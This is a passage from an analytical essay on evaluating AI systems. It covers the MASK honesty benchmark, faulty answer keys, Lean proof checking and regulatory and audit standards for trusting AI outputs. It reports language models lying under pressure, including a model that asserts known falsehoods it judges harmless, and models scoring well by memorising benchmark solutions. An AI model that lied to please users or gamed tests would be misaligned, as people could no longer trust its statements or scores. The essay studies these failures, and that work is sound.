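Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An evaluator who only wants predictions can leave that question open, but she still needs a weak standard of rationality. If a model's degree of belief could be related to its answers in any way at all, it could encode any behaviour, so Smolin and Wilder required that a model become more likely to act as its degree of belief rises. They didn't require the beliefs to be true. A model that consistently mistook healthy patients for ill ones could be just as predictable.

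### How much follows from accuracy

Suppose a model really has a credence of 0.6 that a rash is rosacea and 0.6 that it isn't. Accuracy alone can explain what is wrong with this, without a separate norm of rationality. We can measure the model's inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between its credences and the truth, as in the Brier score but without averaging. If the rash is rosacea, the total is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and it is the same if the rash isn't. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total would be 0.50 either way, so the model could be sure of being more accurate without learning anything about the patient.

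| Credence in rosacea | Credence in not rosacea | Error if rosacea | Error if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |

This works for any two credences a and b in a claim and its negation that don't add up to 1. The credences form a point (a, b) on a graph. The truth is at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between those points. Moving from (a, b) to the nearest point on the line brings you closer to both ends, and lowers the total error by (a + b − 1)² / 2 whether the claim is true or false. In this example, the reduction is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02.

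In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved a general version of this result. If someone's credences break the laws of probability, some other set of credences that obeys them is closer to the truth however the world turns out. No such alternative exists for credences that obey the laws. Hofweber and colleagues use the argument to show that models trained to be truthful ought to have coherent credences, as people ought to.

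The argument depends on how the evaluator measures error. With plain distances instead of squared ones, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would have the same total error as 0.5 and 0.5, which is 1 whichever claim is true, so incoherence would not increase the error. Joyce's proof covers only measures that meet certain conditions. Philosophers now usually assume a strictly proper scoring rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. That assumption is reasonable, since plain distance also rewards exaggeration, but it is not the only one possible.

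A similar argument applies to all-or-nothing beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* supposes that a true belief scores R points, a false one loses W, and having no opinion scores zero. Someone who believes two claims that can't both be true gets R − W if one of them is true and −2W if neither is. If W is bigger than R, both totals are negative, so she would do better with no opinion on either claim. But if R is bigger than W, she scores above zero when one of the claims is true, so accuracy no longer rules out believing both.

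Accuracy also gives little help in choosing among coherent credences. In the table, 0.99 and 0.01 are as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5, and a system could be 99% sure that every mole is harmless without breaking any law of probability. Changes that are guaranteed to improve accuracy may also conflict with the evidence. Suppose the model's evidence makes rosacea exactly 60% likely. It should move from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4, but that would make it less accurate if the rash isn't rosacea. The only coherent pairs certain to be more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6 put the chance of rosacea between about 49% and 51%. Joyce's argument therefore shows that something is wrong with the model's credences, but deciding how to fix them requires evidence.

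### Honesty under pressure

A system that says a rash is rosacea because it wrongly believes so is inaccurate but honest. One that believes the rash is an allergy but says "rosacea" to please the doctor is dishonest, even if the rash turns out to be rosacea. If it does, an ordinary accuracy test would score the dishonest system higher than the honest one.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and two more ask indirectly if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. A model lies if what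 it says under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is accurate if the belief matches the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include asking a model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by something false it has already said.

Among the models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A language model marked the responses and agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched the marking 83.6% of the time.

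Part of the trend towards dishonesty could come from the scoring. A model with no consistent belief about a fact can't lie about it, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose two models each lie about half the things they have beliefs about, but one has beliefs in 60% of the examples and the other in 90%. Their lying rates will be 30% and 45%. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score for honesty.

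MASK also assumes that models tell the truth when nobody is pressuring them. Hofweber and colleagues say their measure of credence won't work for a model that can lie, because the measure relies on the model's answers. MASK partly avoids this problem by comparing answers in two settings, but it would miss a model that told the same lie in both. That is one reason to keep looking for beliefs inside the model.

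Later models have scored much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of Anthropic's 2026 reports, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged them fairly harmless.

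xAI has reported both very high and very low dishonesty rates. According to a forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK and a week later announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. But these come from a revised test that doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. Without results for the same model under both rules, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to greater honesty.

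There is good reason for the revision, since an actor who says he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also notes that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. But the actor's audience knows it is watching a play. If a company tells a chatbot to play a salesman who says a cream is safe for everyone, the chatbot may know it is playing a role while the customer doesn't. An evaluator who cares whether people can rely on what they read should consider what the customer could tell as well as what the model knew.

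### Which judgements need a norm

An evaluator can report many things about a model's apparent beliefs without saying how it ought to think. For example, she can report that its credences in a claim and the claim's negation add up to 1.2, that one number predicts most of its decisions, or that its answer in a press statement differs from its answer to a neutral question.

To say that a model believes something, an evaluator has to decide how much coherence, accuracy and use is enough. Kim was right that she can't do this without a standard of rationality. But she can use that standard to decide whether the word "belief" applies without implying that the model *ought* to be coherent, just as a botanist can use height to decide whether a plant is a tree without implying that it ought to be tall.

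An evaluator needs a norm to call incoherence a fault. If she thinks the model should aim at the truth, and measures error with a proper scoring rule, she can use Joyce's argument to show that incoherence is a fault. To accuse the model of lying, she also has to decide when a false sentence counts as an assertion, and that decision can greatly change the model's score. Tests of coherence, honesty and predictability don't measure whether a belief is justified. A system could pass all of them and still be 99% sure of a diagnosis that the patient's symptoms barely support.

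## Judging answers when there is no reliable answer key

Measuring accuracy or calibration requires a reliable way to check the answer to every question, as a biopsy can check a diagnosis. Evaluators often don't have one. The reference answers may contain mistakes, or nobody may know the answers yet. An evaluator then has to judge an answer partly by the support for it, which people who think accuracy and calibration are enough had hoped to avoid.

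### Mistakes in the key

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after engineers had screened out faulty ones. To solve a problem, a model must fix a bug in a program so that the program passes tests the model never sees. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

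In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of fixing the bug. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the problem description, and many correct solutions failed as a result. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For one problem, the description covered a single bug but the tests checked for three.

OpenAI audited the problems where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the faulty problems still make up 82 of the 500. A model that failed those and solved all the others would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% the best models had reached.

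Faulty tests can also favour systems that have memorised solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning mentioned details from the program's published release notes. Suppose 16 of 100 problems have tests that reject most correct solutions. One system solves 80 of the 84 sound problems and writes correct solutions to the other 16, but the tests reject all 16, so it scores 80. A second system solves 68 of the sound problems and has memorised the official solutions to the faulty ones, so it scores 84 and ranks first.

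*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the risk of memorised answers by using 50 unpublished research calculations collected from physicists. With access to the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists, they found that Astra was right in each of these cases and the original solutions contained subtle errors. The answer key couldn't settle these disagreements because the key itself was in doubt, so someone had to recheck the calculations and decide which was sound.

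When an answer key contains mistakes, some of the answers marked wrong will really be right, and their share grows as the system gets better. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and the system's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If the system is wrong on 20% of questions, about one in six of the answers marked wrong will really be right. If it is wrong on 1%, about five in six will be. An evaluator of a strong system therefore needs to recheck the answers that disagree with her key. But if she rechecks only those, the system's score can only rise, because she won't find any mistakes that the system and the key share. She should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

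### What a proof checker guarantees

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which was completed in 2014.

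Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed logical rules. If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. Lean can therefore check an answer's justification without an answer key.

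A proof can be too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

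People still had several things to confirm. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any such proof, and Xataka applies them to this one. They ask whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line and was already in Lean's mathematical library, so Alpöge hadn't written it himself. Dozens of people compiled the code, a separate tool confirmed that it proved that statement, and several independently written kernels accepted it.

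*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean, found by the security company Trail of Bits, that made an invalid proof of the theorem look correct. Two parts of Lean gave different results when asked for a piece of text at an extremely distant position. One returned nothing and the other returned the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's kernel wasn't at fault. The proof depended on an extra axiom that treats the results of compiled code as correct, and anyone who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen it.

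### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel check cannot settle Buzzard's first question. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems from five popular collections and their variants. The checks found 398 faults that a computer could confirm, including false statements and trivially true ones, though some problems appear in more than one variant.

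One formal statement in an earlier version of these problems concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. It required that no smaller number also be a period, but did not exclude zero. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could meet the requirement. A model could then prove any claim about such sequences, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

Mistakes like these used to be common when AI systems translated mathematics into Lean. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements. Lean compiled 87.2% of the translations, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. Human reviewers agreed with 54 of the 67 rejections.

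Newer models do much better. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that had compiled, but a later review found real translation errors in only four. As with the physics answers, most of the apparent mistakes were the marker's. The later reviewers were also AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, although Zhang and colleagues had first tested the review method against human judgments.

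Even a faithful translation can address the wrong question. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official problem description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that the proof establishes. If so, the theorem is true but OpenAI described it misleadingly. People can settle this only by comparing the theorem with the official problem.

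### A checked theorem with an unchecked argument

Mathematicians usually read a written proof rather than Lean code, and the two can differ. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to turn the argument into Lean, ChatGPT produced a correct proof with the right factors, so Lean's successful check did not show that the original argument was sound. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls a similar failure, in which a translation turns a false statement into a true one, "silent correction".

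Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, as both a paper and Lean code, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five, because it adds up a different series. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the code doesn't show the paper is right, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

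Whether this matters depends on the user. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the code, but a mathematician who wants to borrow an estimate from the paper has to check it herself.

The following month, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three a day later. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 others. The kernel would have rejected a proof that relied on the wrong sign, but a model translating the paper might have silently corrected it.

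Buzzard's Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a similar figure, 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has checked all the others.

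### Contradictions between forecasts

Forecasts have no answer key until the outcomes are known, but an evaluator can look for contradictions between them. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that regulators will approve a new melanoma drug by the end of 2027, and a 30% chance that they will approve it by the end of 2028. Any approval by the first date is also an approval by the second, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

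If the system bet at these odds, a trader could take its money without knowing anything about the drug. He sells the system a $40 ticket that pays $100 if approval comes by the end of 2027. He then buys a $30 ticket from the system that pays $100 if approval comes by the end of 2028, which leaves him $10 ahead. If approval comes by the end of 2027, the two $100 payments cancel out. If it comes in 2028, he receives another $100. If it comes later or never, neither ticket pays.

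The contradiction also means that at least one of the forecasts is off by five percentage points or more, whatever the right probabilities are. If both were less than five points off, the right figure would be above 35% for 2027 and below 35% for 2028, which is impossible because the 2028 figure can't be lower than the 2027 figure.

But passing the check doesn't set a corresponding maximum on error. A system that forecasts 1% and 2% passes, and so does one that forecasts 90% and 95%, although they can't both be close to the truth. Suppose regulators approve the drug in 2027. The inconsistent system then has an average Brier score of 0.43, while the one that gave 1% and 2% scores 0.97, which is much worse. An evaluator who used only consistency would have ranked these two systems the wrong way round. The check also doesn't show which of the contradictory forecasts to change. As with incoherent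 credences, deciding that takes evidence about the drug.

Agreement between different systems has the same weakness. If two AI judges each accept 10% of bad answers, and their mistakes are independent, they will both accept only 1%. If they make the same mistakes, they will both accept 10%, and the second judge adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Many of these were good translations, so the figure doesn't show how often both judges were wrong, but the researchers warn against treating the agreement as independent confirmation. For the same reason, *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating whole textbooks into Lean, relies on human experts to approve the statements.

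### Cited sources and written reasoning

For an answer that cites sources, an evaluator can check whether they support it. One common measure is citation precision:

citations that support the claim they accompany / all citations

A companion measure, citation recall, is the share of claims that have at least one supporting citation. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and gives one citation for each of eight of them, and six of those citations support their claims. Precision is 75% and recall is 60%. If the system left out the other two citations, precision would rise to 100% but recall would stay at 60%, so an evaluator should report both.

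Support from a source is useful evidence that an answer is right, as Chanda and colleagues found with dermatology questions. But an answer can score perfectly on both measures and still be false because its source is false. The AI Incident Database describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, running on the now-outdated GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases, and it advised caution in only three. A marker could have found that the cited papers supported those answers, and would have needed to check separately whether the papers had been retracted.

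A model's written reasoning may be an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. This matters if an evaluator wants to use the reasoning to predict how the model will answer the next question, but not for a Lean proof, which is valid however the model found it.

### From checkable questions to the rest

People who think accuracy and calibration are enough can reasonably reply that an evaluator can measure how often a system is right on questions with known answers, and expect similar results on questions without them. She can test substitutes for an answer key, such as citations, the same way. Citations deserve to be taken seriously in dermatology because someone used a key to compare answers that had supporting citations with answers that didn't. On this view, grounds matter because they indicate accuracy, much as they do for a reliabilist.

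The reply works well when the only difference is that nobody has checked the answers yet. A physicist with a new calculation like the 50 in *TheoPhysEval* has good reason to expect GPT-6 Astra to get it right. If she doubts that her questions belong to the same reference class, she can pay an expert to check some of them. Mathematicians could likewise check a random sample of OpenAI's manuscripts. If they checked 60 and found no false results, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the manuscripts contained one.

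They couldn't learn this from the manuscripts with Lean code, because false results don't have valid proofs. Suppose 5% of all the manuscripts contain a false main result. If the Lean statements are faithful, none of these can be among the 45% that Lean has checked, so the error rate among the rest is about 9%. The truth of the checked results, however many there are, is therefore no reason to trust the unchecked ones.

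Training may also widen the gap between checkable and uncheckable questions, since developers can most easily reward correct answers when they can check them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI's dangers, said that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes this as a warning about AI research, but the remark also suggests why success on testable questions might be a poor guide to performance on untestable ones.

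Chandra and colleagues think physics already shows such a gap. In their experience, AI agents are excellent at calculation but poor at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to an easier related problem when they get stuck. They admit that they can't quantify this and that other researchers' experiences may differ. Someone could ask physicists to rate problems without telling them whether a person or a model suggested each one, which would at least produce a score. But the ratings would reflect what physicists think is worth studying, and checking calculations can't establish whether they are right about that.

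In mathematics, an evaluator has to decide how much support a result needs before it counts, while most of the checking remains undone. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Counting only the Lean-checked manuscripts would credit the model with about 325 papers, while counting everything that nobody had withdrawn would credit it with 719. Suppose a rival model had produced 400 papers, all with Lean code. It would come first on the stricter count and second on the looser one. Nobody knows how many of the unchecked papers are right, so the evaluator can't use accuracy to choose between the counts.

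## Standards of justified trust in regulation, courts and audits

Regulators, judges and hospitals often have to decide whether to accept an AI system's answers before anyone has checked them all. Some have tried to specify in advance what evidence is enough. The best-known attempts don't set a minimum accuracy, and differ on how far a good track record can make up for a lack of explanation.

### Credibility for a stated use

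In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a standard for AI models that drug companies use to show that a drug is safe, effective or well made. The FDA defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular "context of use", meaning how a company uses the model to address a particular question, so a model can't be credible in general.

Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* lists seven steps for assessing a model's credibility. A company states its question, defines the context of use and assesses the model's risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.

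Suppose a company testing a rosacea drug uses the dermatologist's system to read photos of patients' skin. If dermatologists also examine every patient, the system has little influence. If its readings alone determine whether the drug worked, the company needs much stronger evidence that the system is reliable, even though it is right 92% of the time in both cases. When a model is inadequate, a company can test it further, replace it, or bring in other evidence so that less depends on it. Bringing in other evidence can make the model acceptable without making it more accurate.

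The company makes its case to the FDA, whose staff judge it and decide how much evidence a given risk demands. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* is marked as a nonbinding draft, and IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) still described it as one in October. The draft covers only evidence about drugs, so it wouldn't apply to a dermatologist who wants a second opinion from an AI system.

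### Machine evidence in court

Suppose the dermatologist keeps her own diagnosis, it proves wrong, and the patient sues. His lawyer wants to show the jury an AI report that named the right disease. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* says that the committee behind proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 used a similar example. If an expert witness relied on the report, the judge would have to check the expert's methods under the existing Rule 702. That rule may not apply if the lawyer simply submits a printout or calls a technician who ran the program without knowing how it works, and Rule 707 would cover those cases.

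The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the proposal in May. The party offering the AI output would have to show that it will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

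The judge has to find it more likely than not that the method is reliable. This standard sets how sure she must be, but not how reliable the method must be. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that the system's error rate is below 5%, and a 70% chance that it is below 10%. She should exclude the report if "reliable" means wrong less than 5% of the time, but admit it if "reliable" means wrong less than 10% of the time.

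Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been established. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. The judge would also consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. A patient with dark skin couldn't rely on the 92% alone if the system was right on only 78% of patients like him.

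The federal rules committee decided in May 2026 not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI evidence rules. The American Bar Association considers Rule 707 redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The delay harms defendants if, as the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee, parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

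### "Appropriate" accuracy in Europe

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and programs that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must also declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use.

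The evidence consists mainly of the developer's tests and technical documents. Many developers may assess their own compliance, but a medical device usually needs approval from an outside body. The act doesn't define "appropriate", although developers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art. European standards organisations are supposed to supply the details, and developers who follow their standards will be presumed to comply.

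The duty to declare a metric is modest, because a developer can declare 92% accuracy without showing that 92% is enough. A neighbouring article also requires developers to report, where appropriate, how a system performs for the specific groups it is meant to serve, so the dermatologist would learn about the 78% figure.

As passed, the act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the maker of a diagnostic device doesn't have to comply yet.

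### What British policy means by justified trust

The phrase "justified trust" has been part of British AI policy since at least 2021, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. It identified two obstacles to justified trust. Organisations need evidence about whether a system is trustworthy, and they need to communicate that evidence so that other people, such as a hospital's patients, can understand it and trust or distrust the system accordingly.

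This asks for more than justified trust as philosophers usually define it, because the system must also be trustworthy.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the phrase "justified trust" in its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), which describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The techniques it recommends range from bias audits to formal mathematical checks. The department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) addressed the quality of assurance professionals and favoured developing a certification scheme for them. British policy thus relies heavily on these professionals' judgment. It gives them a purpose and methods but doesn't specify what score, for example, a diagnostic system needs.

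### Safety cases and defeaters

British engineers have long used a more exact method, the safety case, for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each can rest on evidence, such as a test result. At each step they have to explain why the evidence or the smaller claims support the larger one.

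In 2020 the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of the assurance case. They wanted a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no realistic new information should overturn its conclusion. Its writers must look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and then answer each one, change the case, or openly accept the remaining doubt as a risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also separate a claim about what somebody measured from the more useful claim it is supposed to support, and they require an argument connecting the two.

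A small case for the dermatologist's system might have the main claim that dermatologists at this hospital may use the system for a second opinion on rashes. Suppose the hospital decides that the system must be right at least 90% of the time on its patients, and that dermatologists must record their own diagnosis before they see the system's answer. For the accuracy requirement, the hospital has the test in which the system got 920 of 1,000 cases right. If those cases were a random sample, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%.

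A reviewer then raises three doubts:

| Defeater | What the hospital finds | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| The system may do worse on dark skin | It got 78 of 100 such cases right, so the true rate is probably below 85% | The claim is false for these patients |
| The developer has updated the system | The new version gets 184 of 200 cases right | The test shows only that the rate is above about 88% |
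| The system may have seen the test cases in training | The cases were published before training ended | The original score is weak evidence |

The hospital could deal with the first doubt by limiting the claim to patients without dark skin. The success rate would rise to 842 out of 900, or 94%, and the case would look stronger. But patients with dark skin would then get no second opinion from the system. The hospital might prefer to have a second dermatologist see them while it looks for a better system.

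The second doubt means that the hospital can no longer rely on the old test as evidence about the current system, and 200 cases are too few to make up for that. The success rate is still 92% (184 out of 200), so the doubt doesn't suggest that the system has got worse, but at that rate the hospital would need somewhat more than 600 cases.

The hospital can judge how much the third doubt matters by comparing how likely the score would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence this way. Suppose a good system has a 90% chance of scoring at least 92%. If an inadequate system has a 60% chance because it remembers published cases, the score is only 1.5 times as likely to come from a good system, and a hospital that began with even odds should be 60% confident in the claim. If the cases were unpublished and an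 inadequate system had only a 5% chance, the score would be 18 times as likely to come from a good system, and the hospital should be about 95% confident.

The hospital still has to choose the 90% target, estimate these probabilities and decide when to stop looking for doubts. It can only answer doubts that somebody thinks of. But writing down the doubts and its answers lets an outsider see which doubts the hospital considered and disagree with its answers.

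### Turning results into evidence

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions. They think the test is rigorous but that people often use its results to support inflated claims about reasoning. Similarly, an evaluator might have access to an AI company for months without running a test that bears on the company's claims. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title and discusses how to ensure that outside evaluators' results are useful.

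Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a general rule. Let D be a decision, such as using a system in a hospital, and let E be the available evidence. An organisation should take the decision only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Conf is the confidence that the evidence justifies the decision, and τ is a threshold set in advance, which is higher when mistakes would be worse. An "evaluability gap" exists when Conf is below τ.

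Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and each find it 94% accurate. Hospital A introduced the system at random, so it can compare patients diagnosed with and without it. It also records when doctors overrule the system, watches for changes in calibration and keeps records that an outsider could audit. Hospital B let doctors use the system wherever they found it helpful and has only the accuracy figure as evidence. They conclude that only Hospital A can defend a decision to deploy the system.

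That depends on what A's records show. If patients did worse with the system, A could confidently decide to stop using it. The example shows that A is in a better position to decide. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that good evidence about a system doesn't make the system safe. Someone who thinks accuracy and calibration are enough could add that A's advantage is mostly better measurements, but she would still need τ to turn them into a decision.

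Srivastava and Sah name six properties that useful evidence needs:

- observability: someone can see what happened;
- attributability: someone can separate the system's effects from other causes;
- intervenability: someone can change the system or switch it off;
- verifiability: an independent person can check the analysis;
- calibration: the organisation's own confidence is calibrated, as well as the system's;
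- temporal validity: the evidence still applies.

They consider the last two especially neglected. To illustrate how evidence ages, they suggest that confidence might decline as

Conf₀ × e^(−λt)

where Conf₀ is the initial confidence, t is time and λ is the rate of decay. Suppose a hospital starts at 0.95 and requires 0.80. At a decay rate of 2% a month, it should test the system again after about nine months, and at 5% after a little over three. Srivastava and Sah say the formula is only illustrative, and it can't be right for every decision. It implies that a hospital with old evidence should become less confident about pausing a system, when old evidence is a good reason to pause.

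They also want different people to produce the evidence, verify it and set the threshold τ, as in a financial audit. Otherwise a team that built a system could lower τ until the system passes.

### The terms on which outsiders get in

For the most advanced AI models, the developer's own staff usually produce the evidence, and the developer decides what outsiders can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means.

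In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the results. NPR reported that in September executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The document signalled that the US government would not regulate the companies for now.

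The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and likened these staff to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

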